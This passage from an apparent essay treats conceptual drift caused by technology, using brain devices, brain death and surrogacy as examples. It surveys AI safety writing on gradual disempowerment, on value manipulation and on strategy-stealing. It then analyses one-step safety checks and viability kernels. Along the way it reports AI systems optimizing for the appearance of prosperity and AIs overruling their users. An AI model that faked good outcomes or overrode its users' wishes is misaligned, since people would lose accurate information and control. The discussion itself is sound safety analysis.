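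Splitting a word is easier, and it loses no information. We could speak of "brain death" and "circulatory death" as separate conditions and stop asking which is the real one. But a hospital still has to know when to stop treatment. Bernat discusses a proposal by Veatch and Ross to let people choose their own definition of death in advance, and thinks it could cause chaos in intensive care. Judges ruling case by case can consider circumstances that no drafter imagined, but their decisions come late. The child in *Johnson v. Calvert* was two when the state's highest court settled who his mother was.

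More knowledge did not answer the question in any of the four cases, and in the case of death it made the question harder. The legal definition was easier to defend before anyone had measured hormones in brain-dead patients or seen their bodies survive for years. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* mentions legal scholars who would admit that brain death is a legal fiction, useful because it draws a clear line. That would at least be honest, though many families would find it hard to accept.

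Bernat also reports that the committees working on the revision agreed that the law should usually change to match accepted medical practice when the two diverge. This is sensible when the practice is good, but it also means that the standard changes with the practice it is supposed to judge. A reference set that researchers update every year has the same problem.

### Had something gone wrong?

Christiano and colleagues claim that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. One objection is that medicine was improving when ventilators made it unclear whether some patients were dead. Ventilators also let many patients recover, and those patients would have died if an overseer had treated the first unclear case as an alarm and banned the machines.

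The claim can survive this objection if we apply it to one patient at a time. Everyone whose death was in doubt had suffered a catastrophic injury, so something had certainly gone wrong for them. But it was the treatment that made it unclear whether they were dead. Without a ventilator, the same injury would have left them clearly dead within minutes, and it is hard to see how the treatment made them worse off than that.

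Surrogacy shows that a question can become unclear even when things go well. A healthy woman gives birth to a healthy child whom two other people want very much, and "Who is the mother?" has no clear answer. This is not a counterexample to the original claim, though, because who counts as the mother is not one of the basic questions about life, health and happiness. Whether someone is dead is a basic question, but the unclear cases all involve disaster. The four histories therefore make the claim doubtful without refuting it. Refuting it would require someone like Ann, if her devices worked and she was glad to have them.

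A missing answer may not be bad in itself. *What is conceptual disruption?* proposes that conceptual disruption is an interruption in a concept's functioning. If so, something has failed, but it may only be the word. How much this matters depends on who needs the answer. Nobody suffers because a cluster of cells in a dish is neither clearly an embryo nor clearly not one, as long as researchers have rules for what they may do with it. But Tucker's family suffered a great deal when surgeons acted on one answer before any court or legislature had chosen it, and the family learned only afterwards that this answer would count.

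A defender of the original claim can reply that these conditions were easy because the changes were slow, affected few questions at once, and left the people who had to decide as capable as before. All three points seem historically accurate to me, but some support the claim better than others.

The pace matters for a simple reason. If new unclear questions arise at a rate of *r* a year and each takes *T* years to settle, then in the long run

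unsettled questions = *r* × *T*.

If a new question arises every four years and each takes twelve years to settle, about three are open at any time, which courts and committees can manage. If ten arose each year, about 120 would be open. Nothing in the four histories suggests that *T* is getting much shorter. The stem-cell society revised its guidelines after four years, but the attempt to revise the law on death ended without agreement.

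These questions were also easier to settle because most other concepts stayed clear. The California court could decide who the mother was by asking what the Calverts had intended, because nobody doubted what an intention was or whose it was. The Harvard committee could define death by the absence of reflexes and breathing because doctors agreed on how to test for those. If many concepts became unclear at once, there would be fewer clear ones to use in redefining each of them.

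The members of Beecher's committee were not on ventilators themselves, and the judges in *Johnson v. Calvert* had not been created by a new process that altered their judgment. But Hillenbrink and Löhr argue in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* that technologies such as the ventilator can reshape people's moral beliefs as well as their actions. A doctor trained today learns brain death as routine, and Bernat finds that nearly all neurologists accept it, while philosophers often attack it. The neurologists may accept it because they understand it better, or because they have worked with it for so long.

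## Can a careful AI keep answers clear when others are changing the world?

Suppose Ann's hospital uses an AI that never takes a step that could make it unclear whether a patient is alive. It offers drugs, scans and physiotherapy, but no brain devices. Another clinic sells the devices to healthy people, who think faster with them. Within a few years employers prefer people who have the devices, Ann's sister has forty of them, and a candidate for mayor has ninety. The hospital's AI has kept its rule, but the city is now full of people whom words like "alive" no longer clearly describe.

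The rule binds only one actor. Suppose 100 developers could each release a technology that blurs a basic question, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.3%.

If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the exponent drops to 99 and the chance rises to 13.5%. This calculation overstates the danger of technologies that affect only the people who choose them. It also leaves out the pressure that one release puts on everyone else.

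### Rivals, attackers and everyone else

Rivals may accept a world where human questions lack clear answers in order to get ahead, even if they don't want one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, even if no AI seizes power. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI systems decide. A hospital that refused to install devices its competitors were selling would face the same pressure.

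Other actors might want questions to have no clear answer. A company that had to pay compensation for every death its product caused would save money if nobody could say which customers had died. An attacker might instead want to change what people value, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of the paperclip advertisement.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a defense that doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the manipulation. Before watching, the viewer didn't care which of a thousand advertisements she saw. Her AI could predict what she would think after each one. If she would regard a world full of paperclips as a bad outcome after 999 of them and love it after the other, the AI should go by the 999 judgments, even if she will actually see the advertisement that makes her love it. To use this defense against an adversary, the AI must also work out what the adversary might have done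 instead. They are unsure whether an AI could do this reliably.

The defense works because manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it. It can fail when nobody designed the change. In one example, the atmosphere slowly damages people's thinking. Most possible atmospheres might be harmful, with the familiar one an exception. If so, the AI would find that most of our possible selves go mad, and a simple majority would favor the conclusions of the mad ones.

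Many changes will happen without anyone deciding that they should. Ann's sister got her first device because her colleagues had them, and they got theirs for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect such network effects in culture, where going without AI becomes harder as more of social life passes through it. The clinic's first thousand customers have a real choice, but the last thousand may have to choose between a device and unemployment, even though nobody decided that everyone should have one.

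### Values outside their familiar range

The AIs changing the world may be serving their users faithfully. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that even aligned AIs could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep up. People's values would then no longer apply, or would give "essentially random answers". New technology might have the same effect without AI, but Dai expected AI to speed up technological progress more than our understanding of how to handle it.

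He compared human values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. An image classifier can label thousands of ordinary photographs correctly and then label a slightly altered bus an ostrich. Our values also come from a limited range of experience. An AI that searches very hard for what we like most might find something our values misjudge in the same way, such as a game nobody can stop playing or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

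A random answer can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose Ann's niece has to say whether her employer may delete one of four running copies of a colleague. She says no in the morning and yes in the afternoon, and her values don't settle the matter. An AI that takes either answer as her wish will be acting on noise. One commenter told Dai that he would be indifferent between two completely alien situations. Dai replied that our values apply to our mental models of the world, so we may be unable to evaluate a situation too strange for us to model. If so, an honest AI should report that the niece has no view yet, rather than that she doesn't mind.

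Christiano agreed in the comments that people behave badly in some situations, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since the available remedies seemed quite different. Dai answered that it had changed his estimate of the danger. He had thought of human judgment as software with a few rare bugs, and now thought it might be sensible only in a small region that is hard to define. A careful AI can learn where a few bugs are and avoid them, but if the sensible region is small, gradual drift in almost any new direction will eventually leave it.

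Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly as well as react, which should help them notice when a situation is too strange for their instincts. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and it isn't obvious what a confused person should do. Shah granted that some arguments can probably mislead explicit reasoning too, but pointed out that such reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. In his Alignment Newsletter, he called the problems Dai raised real and neglected, and hoped that training the people who supervise AI could prevent them.

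That training would do little about rivals. Dai thinks manipulation is easier than defense, because an attacker can measure whether people have adopted the desired values, while a defender must distinguish manipulation from useful information. People with simple values have a further advantage. Someone certain that the universe should contain as many paperclips as possible can tell an AI to block every message that might change his mind, but someone who hopes to learn more about what is good can't do that without giving up the chance to learn.

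### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano is more hopeful about competition, if people's AIs are as capable as their rivals'. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he sets out the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. "Flexible" means useful for many purposes, so the group does not have to know yet what it wants. If a rival builds power stations and chip factories, an AI working for people can build them too, and hold them until its users decide how to use them. On this assumption, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should end up with roughly 90% of the influence.

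Christiano also lists ways the assumption can fail, some of which come from human fragility. A rival AI that could survive without a breathable atmosphere might threaten to destroy it, and people could not make an equivalent threat. People also want to enjoy some of their resources now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI, but Dai replies that we could still lose much of the future's potential value. In the discussion, Christiano adds that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

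Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose to rivals that exploit them. For example, a user who doesn't understand a subtle strategy may not let her AI copy it. Christiano replies that the AI should follow the user's broader wish, such as "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than any particular instruction. It should also go by what the user would prefer on reflection. Several readers, including Dai, were still unsure how this differed from overruling the user.

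Even if the assumption holds, it protects influence and not clarity. Suppose the clinic's customers do well because of their devices. People who copy this strategy will keep their share of influence, but they will have devices in their heads too, and it may be no clearer whether they are alive than whether their rivals are. If they copy only the strategies that keep such questions clear, they may grow more slowly. Suppose they begin with 90% of all resources and grow by 10% a year, while their rivals grow by 20%. After 25 years the ratio between them will be

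9 × (1.10/1.20)²⁵ ≈ 1,

so the two sides will be about equal, and the careful side will then fall behind.

### Would people be able to tell?

Whether people have lost influence can itself be hard to judge. A minister might sign a law that one AI drafted and another summarized for her. The voters who elected her learned about her from AI-written news, and a third AI checks whether the law is working. Even though all of this is public, there might be no determinate answer to whether people still govern the country.

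Kulveit and colleagues expect growing wealth to mask such a shift. People might have more money, less crime and better public services while their decisions mattered less and less. Societies have always needed human workers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments and companies a reason to look after them, and we have never seen what happens without that need. Kulveit and colleagues also say we often have no outside reference point for measuring how well a whole society serves its people. The shift could occur even if every AI followed its own instructions, so inspecting the AIs one at a time would not reveal it.

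In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, educated people are unsure whether things are going well or badly. They do get richer for a while, partly because the AI systems are optimizing for the appearance of prosperity, among other things. This story is a problem for the idea that unclear answers can serve as a warning. The answers do become unclear, but people experience that as an ordinary political disagreement with reasonable arguments on both sides.

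Several papers from 2026 suggest other ways that people might lose the ability to judge. *Memetic Capture* argues that people who undergo cultural loss can't recognize it, as they could economic or political disempowerment, because culture shapes the preferences by which they would judge the change. People who would once have hated the new culture may come to like it. But the claim that they can't recognize the loss seems too strong, since people criticize their own cultures all the time and can read old books or visit other countries. A change that reached every country at once would remove some of these comparisons, though.

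People may also get out of practice. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions lose some of their ability to exercise judgment every time they bypass people. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the knowledge and standing to challenge a decision. The minister, for example, could still legally reject the draft law but would no longer know anyone who could write another.

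Relying on AI need not have this effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, says that whether deference disempowers someone depends on whether it distorts her view of reality or leads her to value judgments that aren't authentically her own. She may lose nothing by asking an AI to do her taxes, but a good deal by letting it tell her whether her marriage is worth saving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about societies. Reasonable decisions can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge them, but people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules and take back their authority.

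*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* makes the more optimistic argument that powerful AI should help humanity steer its future. A reply accepts this but predicts that human reasoning will still lose relative influence as machines do more of the steering. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped for a decade, people would have time to notice what had changed and perhaps to settle some of the unclear questions. So far, though, the assumption has held up well.

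A careful AI could at least measure things that remain clear. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of major business decisions AI systems make, and what share of widely read or watched material people create. A fall in people's share from 80% to 20% would be informative even if nobody could say at which percentage people stopped being in control. The AI would still have to decide whether to abstain, push back, shelter its users or agree with others to change things slowly.

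### Abstaining and pushing back

Abstaining is the simplest policy, and it keeps the AI from causing the drift itself, but it gives up influence. *What failure looks like* describes some states that slow down and rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. The people who care most about keeping questions clear would then have the least say over whether they stay clear.

A policy of abstaining can also leave an AI unable to act. In a world full of new technology, it would face many choices that its user's values don't settle. Dai points out that asking the user might corrupt her judgment, for instance if the AI had to explain a very strange situation persuasively enough for her to form a view. An AI that is too cautious will do nothing or settle for poor options that seem safe, while a less cautious one may change her values by accident.

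Pushing back means undoing or preventing the changes that others make. Whether this can succeed depends partly on how quickly the AI can act compared with everyone else. To stop the clinic and its imitators, the hospital's AI would have to get the devices banned, watch for secret workshops, and win over voters who like being able to think faster. A city in which one AI succeeded in doing all this would be very different from the city it set out to preserve. It might still be clear that people were alive, but it would be less clear whether they were free from interference, which is also on Christiano and colleagues' list of basic matters.

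Governments face the same difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that tries to protect its citizens from harmful AI-driven changes in culture. To do this, it needs power over what people may say and publish, which gives it great control over how they understand the world. People then depend on the state to keep culture good for them, while the state is under its own pressure to rely on people less. Well-meaning defenders may also adopt their opponents' methods. Dai said he might accept trying to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. If both sides reason this way, both add to the confusion while blaming each other for it.

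### A sheltered place to think

The AI could instead leave the wider world alone and keep its users in familiar conditions, as Christiano and colleagues suggest in response to the bad atmosphere. The AI doesn't need to know why a new atmosphere drives people mad. It can use the simple rule that people should, where possible, keep living in conditions like those they are adapted to. If some change is unavoidable, it should look for the new conditions most like the old ones. Christiano and colleagues think a slow, conservative path and fairly unsophisticated reasoning would be enough at first, because an atmosphere, unlike an adversary, doesn't look for ways around the precautions.

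"Familiar" here has to mean familiar from human history. If the AI instead preserved whatever would happen if it did nothing, it might preserve something harmful that other AIs had already arranged.

In Ann's city, a shelter might be a valley where nobody has a brain device and doctors can still tell who is alive. The people there would still have clear answers about themselves but would find it harder to judge the world outside. After fifty years, someone from the valley who met the mayor might have no idea what to make of him. If the AI also screened their news to protect them from manipulation, they would know only what it let through about the outside world. Dai warns that cutting off all outside contact would be very bad for people's moral development.

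Shah raised a related doubt about having AIs learn values from people in safe, familiar surroundings. He said he would often trust people in a difficult situation more than people who reason about it from afar. His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Christiano and Dai replied that the sheltered people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought would improve their views, and that the shelter was meant to let them wait until they were ready. This is a good reply if the shelter exists only in an AI's calculations about what people would think under ideal conditions. A real sheltered community may not be able to wait, because its neighbors keep changing.

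A sheltered community might also thrive on its own terms but have little say in what happened elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new tools for making and sharing traditional art but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. If AI companies could outbid the community for land and energy, it might not be able to keep the valley.

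### Agreeing to go slowly

Christiano and colleagues also suggest that AIs could agree with one another to change things slowly, though they don't say how this would work. Such an agreement is the only one of the four options that reduces drift without requiring the careful side to fall behind or take control. If new unclear questions arise half as often and take just as long to settle, half as many will be open at any time.

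An agreement needs terms that everyone can check. "Do not make it unclear whether people are alive" would be a poor rule, because each party could claim that its latest device was too small a change to matter. "Install no more than two devices per patient per year" would be easier to enforce. Ann would then reach 100 devices in fifty years instead of two, which would give people much longer to decide what to call her at each stage. But this limit would only slow the changes, and people who judge what is normal by the last few years might notice slower changes less.

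An agreement to hold back also needs everyone who could cause the change to take part. If 99 of the 100 developers in the earlier example kept to it, the last could still release the technology, and might gain more by doing so because its competitors had held back. Shah said he would prefer to avoid a world of competing superintelligent AIs, and had no great answer to the problem if it arose. Dai hoped that AIs might become very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each could verify. But he expected the terms to reflect how much power each side already had, which would favor those with simple values if they had been winning the competition.

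There may also be a legal obstacle. Competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually hurt their customers. A court could see an agreement to hold back brain devices for safety in much the same way, so companies have a reason to be careful about even discussing one. The same legal questions might well arise if their AIs negotiated the agreement. Until those questions are settled, a company can still slow down on its own, but it then gives up sales while its competitors carry on.

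## Can a check made one step at a time prevent the drift?

An agreement to go slowly needs a rule that each AI can apply before it acts, and so does a careful AI with no agreement to rely on. The easiest kind to apply is a one-step check, which permits or forbids the next action by examining only that action and the state it leads to. It requires no memory of how the world reached its current state, and it seems to require no forecast of where the world is going.

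Such checks have their best chance if an AI can judge determinacy honestly, so suppose it can. For any state, it can say whether the question "Is Ann alive?" clearly has an answer, clearly lacks one, or falls in between. Ann's surgeons are still replacing a hundredth of her diseased brain each week. Say the question clearly has an answer up to week 15 and clearly lacks one from week 30 to week 70. In weeks 16 to 29, nobody can say whether it has an answer.

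### Four checks on Ann's surgeons

A check that allows any small, fully understood change would pass all hundred of Ann's operations, because each one qualifies. A stricter limit of a thousandth at a time wouldn't help, because the check would then pass a thousand operations and Ann would end up in the same condition. The check turns the tolerance principle into a rule of action, and every step in a sorites series satisfies that rule.

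A late check also examines the resulting state, but refuses an operation only if the question would clearly lack an answer afterwards. It stops the thirtieth operation. By then Ann has 29 devices and has spent fourteen weeks in conditions where nobody could say whether the question had an answer. Removing the devices would not restore the tissue, so the refusal does little to help her. However, several philosophers, including Raffman and Fara, reject the idea that a borderline case can be *clearly* borderline. If they are right, the question never clearly lacks an answer, and the late check allows all hundred operations.

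The clear-answer check reverses the burden of proof by allowing an operation only if the question would clearly have an answer afterwards. It therefore stops the sixteenth operation and leaves Ann with 15 devices. Strictly, the check should require a clear *yes*, because the question would also have a clear answer if the surgeons killed her. This requirement makes the permitted region smaller but doesn't change the reasoning.

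The viable-set check takes later events into account. The viable set contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the world in the determinate region for ever, whatever others do within stated limits. The check allows an action only if the world is sure to be in that set afterwards. It differs from the clear-answer check only when something besides the surgeons is changing the world, because otherwise the surgeons can stop whenever they like.

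### Why the clear-answer check can work

Write *D* for the determinate region, *x*₀ for the state at the start and *x*ₙ for the state after *n* steps. The clear-answer check keeps the world in *D* for ever on three assumptions:

- The starting state *x*₀ is in *D*.
- Only the AI's actions change the state, and the AI can always do nothing.
- The check never errs, so it permits an action only if the resulting state is in *D*.

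The proof is by induction. The claim holds for *x*₀ by the first assumption. Suppose *x*ₙ is in *D*. If the AI does nothing, the next state is also *x*ₙ, which is in *D*. If the AI acts, the check has permitted the action, so the next state is in *D*. So the claim holds after any number of steps.

The sorites argument also moves from each case to the next, but its reason for concluding that Ann is alive in week 16 is that she was alive in week 15, whereas the check is based on week 16 itself. So the proof leads to a true conclusion, although both arguments have the same form.

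Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, state a general version for systems that change in discrete steps. Such a system can never leave a region if and only if every step that starts inside the region ends inside it. They call this a tautology, but warn that proving a particular system satisfies the condition can still be hard.

The second assumption is already false for Ann, because her disease keeps destroying the rest of her brain after the check has stopped her surgeons. We will turn to changes the AI doesn't control after looking at what happens when the check itself is imperfect.

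### When the check sometimes errs

Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance that the check wrongly passes an action that leads out of the determinate region, independently of every other step. The chance of at least one wrong pass in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To bring this down to 1%, the designers would need a check that errs only about once in 100,000 steps.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. In week 3, no single operation can take Ann out of the determinate region, so even a bad check can't make this mistake. Around week 15, one operation may be enough, and those cases are also the hardest to judge. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 steps happen far from the edge, where the check never errs, and 50 happen close to it, where the check errs 2% of the time. The average error rate is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 64%. But an AI that took all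 1,000 steps close to the edge would have only about a two in a billion chance of avoiding a wrong pass, while an AI that stayed far from the edge would have no wrong passes. Testing the check on a typical mixture of cases would measure only the average error rate, which doesn't show how much the risk differs between these AIs.

An AI may well end up near the limit of what the check allows. If patients benefit from every extra device, an AI that tries to help them will add as many as the check allows. It may also consider thousands of possible actions and carry out the most attractive one that passes. Some of the actions that pass will be ones the check should have refused, and these may be among the most attractive because they go further than any action it should have allowed.

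Judgment also tends to get worse away from familiar cases. In his theoretical work in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut assumes that what an agent has learned about one state transfers less reliably to less similar states. He proposes that agents ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. He and his colleagues have proved that an agent that does this can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. But their proof assumes that the agent can measure the similarity of two states perfectly.

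Recognizing an unfamiliar state can be hard. Plaut describes a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The experimenters tried several ways of deciding when the agent should hand over to a mentor. A simple method, which asked for help whenever the agent had no strong preference for any action, was among the best. Some of the more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than those detectors usually face; the changes that make up gradual drift are even subtler.

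The check can wrongly approve one step and still prevent further drift. It applies to each new state separately, so an error in week 16 does not mean that the step in week 17 is permitted, and an AI that can reverse its last action may go back. If it can't, it may have no permitted action left, since even doing nothing keeps the world in a state that the check would reject.

Leaving a margin gives some protection. Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, observes that a system is more robust the further it is from the boundary of the region where it has to stay. If Ann's surgeons stopped at 10 devices instead of 15, misjudging the timing by a week or two would do no harm.

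### When the edge is blurred

The surgeons have to measure a margin from some point, and week 15 counted as the last clear case only for convenience. The boundary of "clearly has an answer" seems as blurred as the boundary of "alive". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. If "clearly has an answer" has borderline cases, then "clearly clearly has an answer" presumably has them too, and so on. This makes it harder to say what a check that never errs would be. If week 15 is a borderline case of a clear answer, nothing settles whether the check errs by passing it.

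One way to describe a blurred edge is to say that the clear cases never lie right next to the clear non-cases. Write *F*(*k*) for "the question has an answer in week *k*", and *C* for "clearly". The first *gap principle* is then:

if *C* not-*F*(*k* + 1), then not-*CF*(*k*).

If the question clearly lacks an answer one week, it did not clearly have one the week before. For "clearly has an answer" to have no sharp boundary either, the same principle must hold with *CF* in place of *F*, then with *CCF*, and so on without end.

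Fara argues in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) that these principles cannot all be true of a finite series. Her target is the view that some vague sentences are neither true nor false. People who hold it usually treat being true as the same thing as being clearly true, so whenever they have established a sentence, they may put "clearly" in front of it. Suppose that the question has no answer in week 50. Then:

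- *F*(50) is false, and so clearly false.
- By the first gap principle, *CF*(49) is false, and so clearly false.
- By the second gap principle, *CCF*(48) is false, and so clearly false.
- After fifty applications, *F*(0) with fifty "clearly"s in front of it is false.

But before the first operation the question had an answer. *F*(0) is true, so it is clearly true, and clearly clearly true, and so on up to fifty repetitions of "clearly". This contradicts the last line of the argument. A longer series leads to the same kind of contradiction, but takes more gap principles to reach it.

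In *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, Wright (1992) had already derived a paradox from a single principle of this kind. Suppose it is clear that a week is never clearly a clear case when the next week is clearly not a clear case. Using a similar rule for adding "clearly", Wright proves that if week 16 is clearly not a clear case, then week 15 is clearly not one either. Repeating this step leads back to week 0, so there are no clear cases.

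Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Many now blame the account of valid reasoning that lets people add "clearly" so freely, and replace it with a weaker one. Wright (2010) goes further in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, calling higher-order vagueness an illusion caused by misunderstanding ordinary vagueness.

A working check does not have to wait for the outcome. It must permit or refuse every proposed operation, so it sets a sharp limit even if the meaning of "alive" has none. The limit is safe as long as it falls well inside the clear cases, and we can tell that week 5 is a clear case without knowing where the clear cases end. If the hospital sets the limit at ten devices, Ann will at worst miss a few weeks of permissible treatment because of the blurred boundary.

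The hospital should set this limit in advance, because if the judge decides each week whether the next case is "still clear enough", the meaning of that phrase can drift in the same way as the meaning of "alive". But a fixed number only limits changes that somebody has thought of counting. Ten devices of a new design might replace as much of Ann's brain as fifty of the old ones.

### Waiting at the edge

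Even an error-free check with a precise boundary can fail when others are changing the world. In a simple model, the possible states are positions 0, 1, 2 and so on along a line, and the questions people care about have determinate answers only up to position 6. In each round, the AI moves the position up or down by 1 or leaves it unchanged, but can't take it below 0. Then the rest of the world may push it up.

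Suppose first that each push is at most 1. The clear-answer check lets the AI wait at 6, because questions have determinate answers there. The world then pushes the position to 7, which is outside the determinate region, even though the AI has obeyed the check throughout.

The AI could have prevented this. From any position between 1 and 6, it can move down by 1, and the push can at most cancel that move. At 0 it can stay still, and the push takes it no further than 1. The viable set is therefore 0 to 6, the whole determinate region. The clear-answer check fails even though the AI can stay in this region from any position in it.

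This check fails because it examines the position before the world has replied. The viable-set check permits a move only if every possible reply leaves the position in the viable set. So the AI may end its move at 5 or below, and from 6 it must move down. The order of moves matters in such games because the second player may gain an advantage from knowing the first player's choice, as *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains. Letting the disturbance go second therefore gives a cautious estimate.

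Suppose that the world pushes harder further along the line. If the AI's move leaves the position below 4, the push is at most 1, but from 4 on it can be 2. This might happen if each new technology makes the next one easier to build. Keeping the clear-answer check and leaving room for the next push would then not be enough. The AI could stop at 4, since a push of 2 would take the position only to 6. But from 6 the AI can get no lower than 5, and another push of 2 would take the position to 7.

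At positions 5 and 6, then, every basic question still has a clear answer, but the AI can no longer be sure of keeping it that way. From 5, where nothing looks wrong yet, the best the AI can do is move to 4. If the world keeps pushing as hard as it can, the AI then ends up at 6 and, a turn later, at 7. If the AI starts its turn at 4, it can move to 3, where the push is at most 1 and can't take it past 4. The viable set is therefore 0 to 4, and to stay in it the AI must end each of its own moves at 3 or below.

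If the world can push by 2 everywhere, the viable set is empty. Suppose the AI starts at 0 and always goes as low as it can. The strongest pushes leave it at 2 after the first round, and then at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. No check or more complicated rule can prevent this, because no sequence of moves works. An AI that starts at 0 and looks only five rounds ahead would miss the problem, because it would find a plan that keeps it inside the determinate region for all five.

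The pushes may also come from other careful AIs. Suppose two of them share a single position, currently 5, and each proposes to move it up by 1. Each applies the clear-answer check to its own move, sees that it leads to 6, and goes ahead, so together they reach 7. Plaut says that harm from several agents that are each safe on their own falls largely outside his approach, which focuses on how a single agent copes with unfamiliar situations.

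### The theory behind the viable set

Mathematicians and engineers have studied problems like this for decades. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces the field to a 1976 attempt to put the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became the idea that many futures can follow from the same state, and "necessity" became a set of constraints that must hold at every moment. The theory was meant to apply to economies and living things as well as machines.

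The central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one possible future satisfies the constraints forever. When there are outside disturbances that nobody controls, such as the pushes on the line, the relevant set is what Aubin and colleagues call the *guaranteed* viability kernel, the states from which some choice of actions keeps the constraints satisfied whatever the disturbances are. The viable sets on the line are examples of guaranteed kernels.

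*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes a way to compute such a set. Start with the whole determinate region, *V*₀ = *D*, and keep removing the states from which the AI can't be sure of staying in what is left:

*V*ₙ₊₁ = the states in *V*ₙ from which some action keeps the next state in *V*ₙ, whatever the disturbance.

The calculation ends when a round removes nothing. On the line where the push is 2 from position 4 onward, the first round removes position 6, the second removes position 5 and the third removes nothing, which leaves positions 0 to 4. Where the push is 2 everywhere, the first five rounds remove positions 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, one per round, and the sixth removes both 1 and 0.

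The viable-set check works for much the same reason as the clear-answer check did in a world where nothing else moved. Whenever the world is in the viable set, some action will keep it there whatever others do, so the check always permits at least one action. It permits only actions of this kind, so the next state is also in the viable set. By induction, a world that starts in the viable set never leaves it, and therefore never leaves the determinate region.

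For systems without disturbances, Aubin and colleagues prove that this check is also no stricter than necessary. Their *regulation map* lists, for each state in the viability kernel, the actions that lead to another state in the kernel. It is the most permissive rule that keeps the system in the kernel, because allowing any other action would allow a step out. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that a system outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but will fail within a finite time whatever its controller does. They conclude that avoiding failure at each step is not enough.

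A one-step check can therefore prevent the drift, but only if long-range prediction has gone into the set it uses. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe functions that store the result of such predictions. A *safety certificate* replaces a condition on a system's whole future with a condition on single states, which is much easier to check. One kind gives each state *x* a value

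*V*(*x*) = min{*ℓ*(*x*), the largest *V* of any state the controller can reach next},

where *ℓ*(*x*) is the distance from *x* to the edge of the permitted region, and is negative outside it. *V*(*x*) is then the smallest distance the system will ever have from the edge if its controller does as well as possible, and the system can stay safe if this value is not negative. When there are disturbances, the controller has to assume the worst one. On the line where the push is 2 from position 4 on, position 5 is still a distance of 1 from the edge, but its value is negative because the world can force the AI past 6. The AI only has to look this value up, but somebody had to work through the later rounds to calculate it.

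Wang and colleagues give the example of a small car that must stay on a track. The car can travel at up to 1.5 metres per second and brake at 1 metre per second squared. At full speed it needs about 1.1 metres to slow down to its minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, but at half a metre per second it needs only 12 centimetres. The faster it goes, the farther it must stay from the edge of the track to be safe. If a check tested only whether the car would still be on the track a moment later, the car would keep passing until it could no longer stop or turn in time.

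Engineers build such calculations into *safety filters*, which replace a controller's commands with safer ones only when the original commands would endanger safety. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending the idea to conversations between people and AI systems. In its example, a filter changes what the AI is about to say to specify a microwave-safe bowl, because the original wording could lead to an accident later in the exchange. But a person using a microwave behaves fairly predictably, and a city full of people with new brain devices is harder to predict.

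### What the prediction requires

The calculation is manageable for a car because engineers have good equations for how cars move. But the usual method stores a table of states, and according to Aubin and colleagues, this table becomes very large once a state has more than four or five dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, five dimensions need ten billion entries and ten need 10²⁰. A useful description of Ann's city would surely have many more than ten dimensions.

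Wang and colleagues recommend machine learning for problems with many dimensions, but both learned sets and sets calculated on a grid can be wrong. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that existing methods for computing viability kernels may classify unsafe states as safe when the grid is not infinitely fine. It offers an alternative that errs only by classifying safe states as unsafe. This kind of error seems preferable here, since a check that is too strict can be loosened later.

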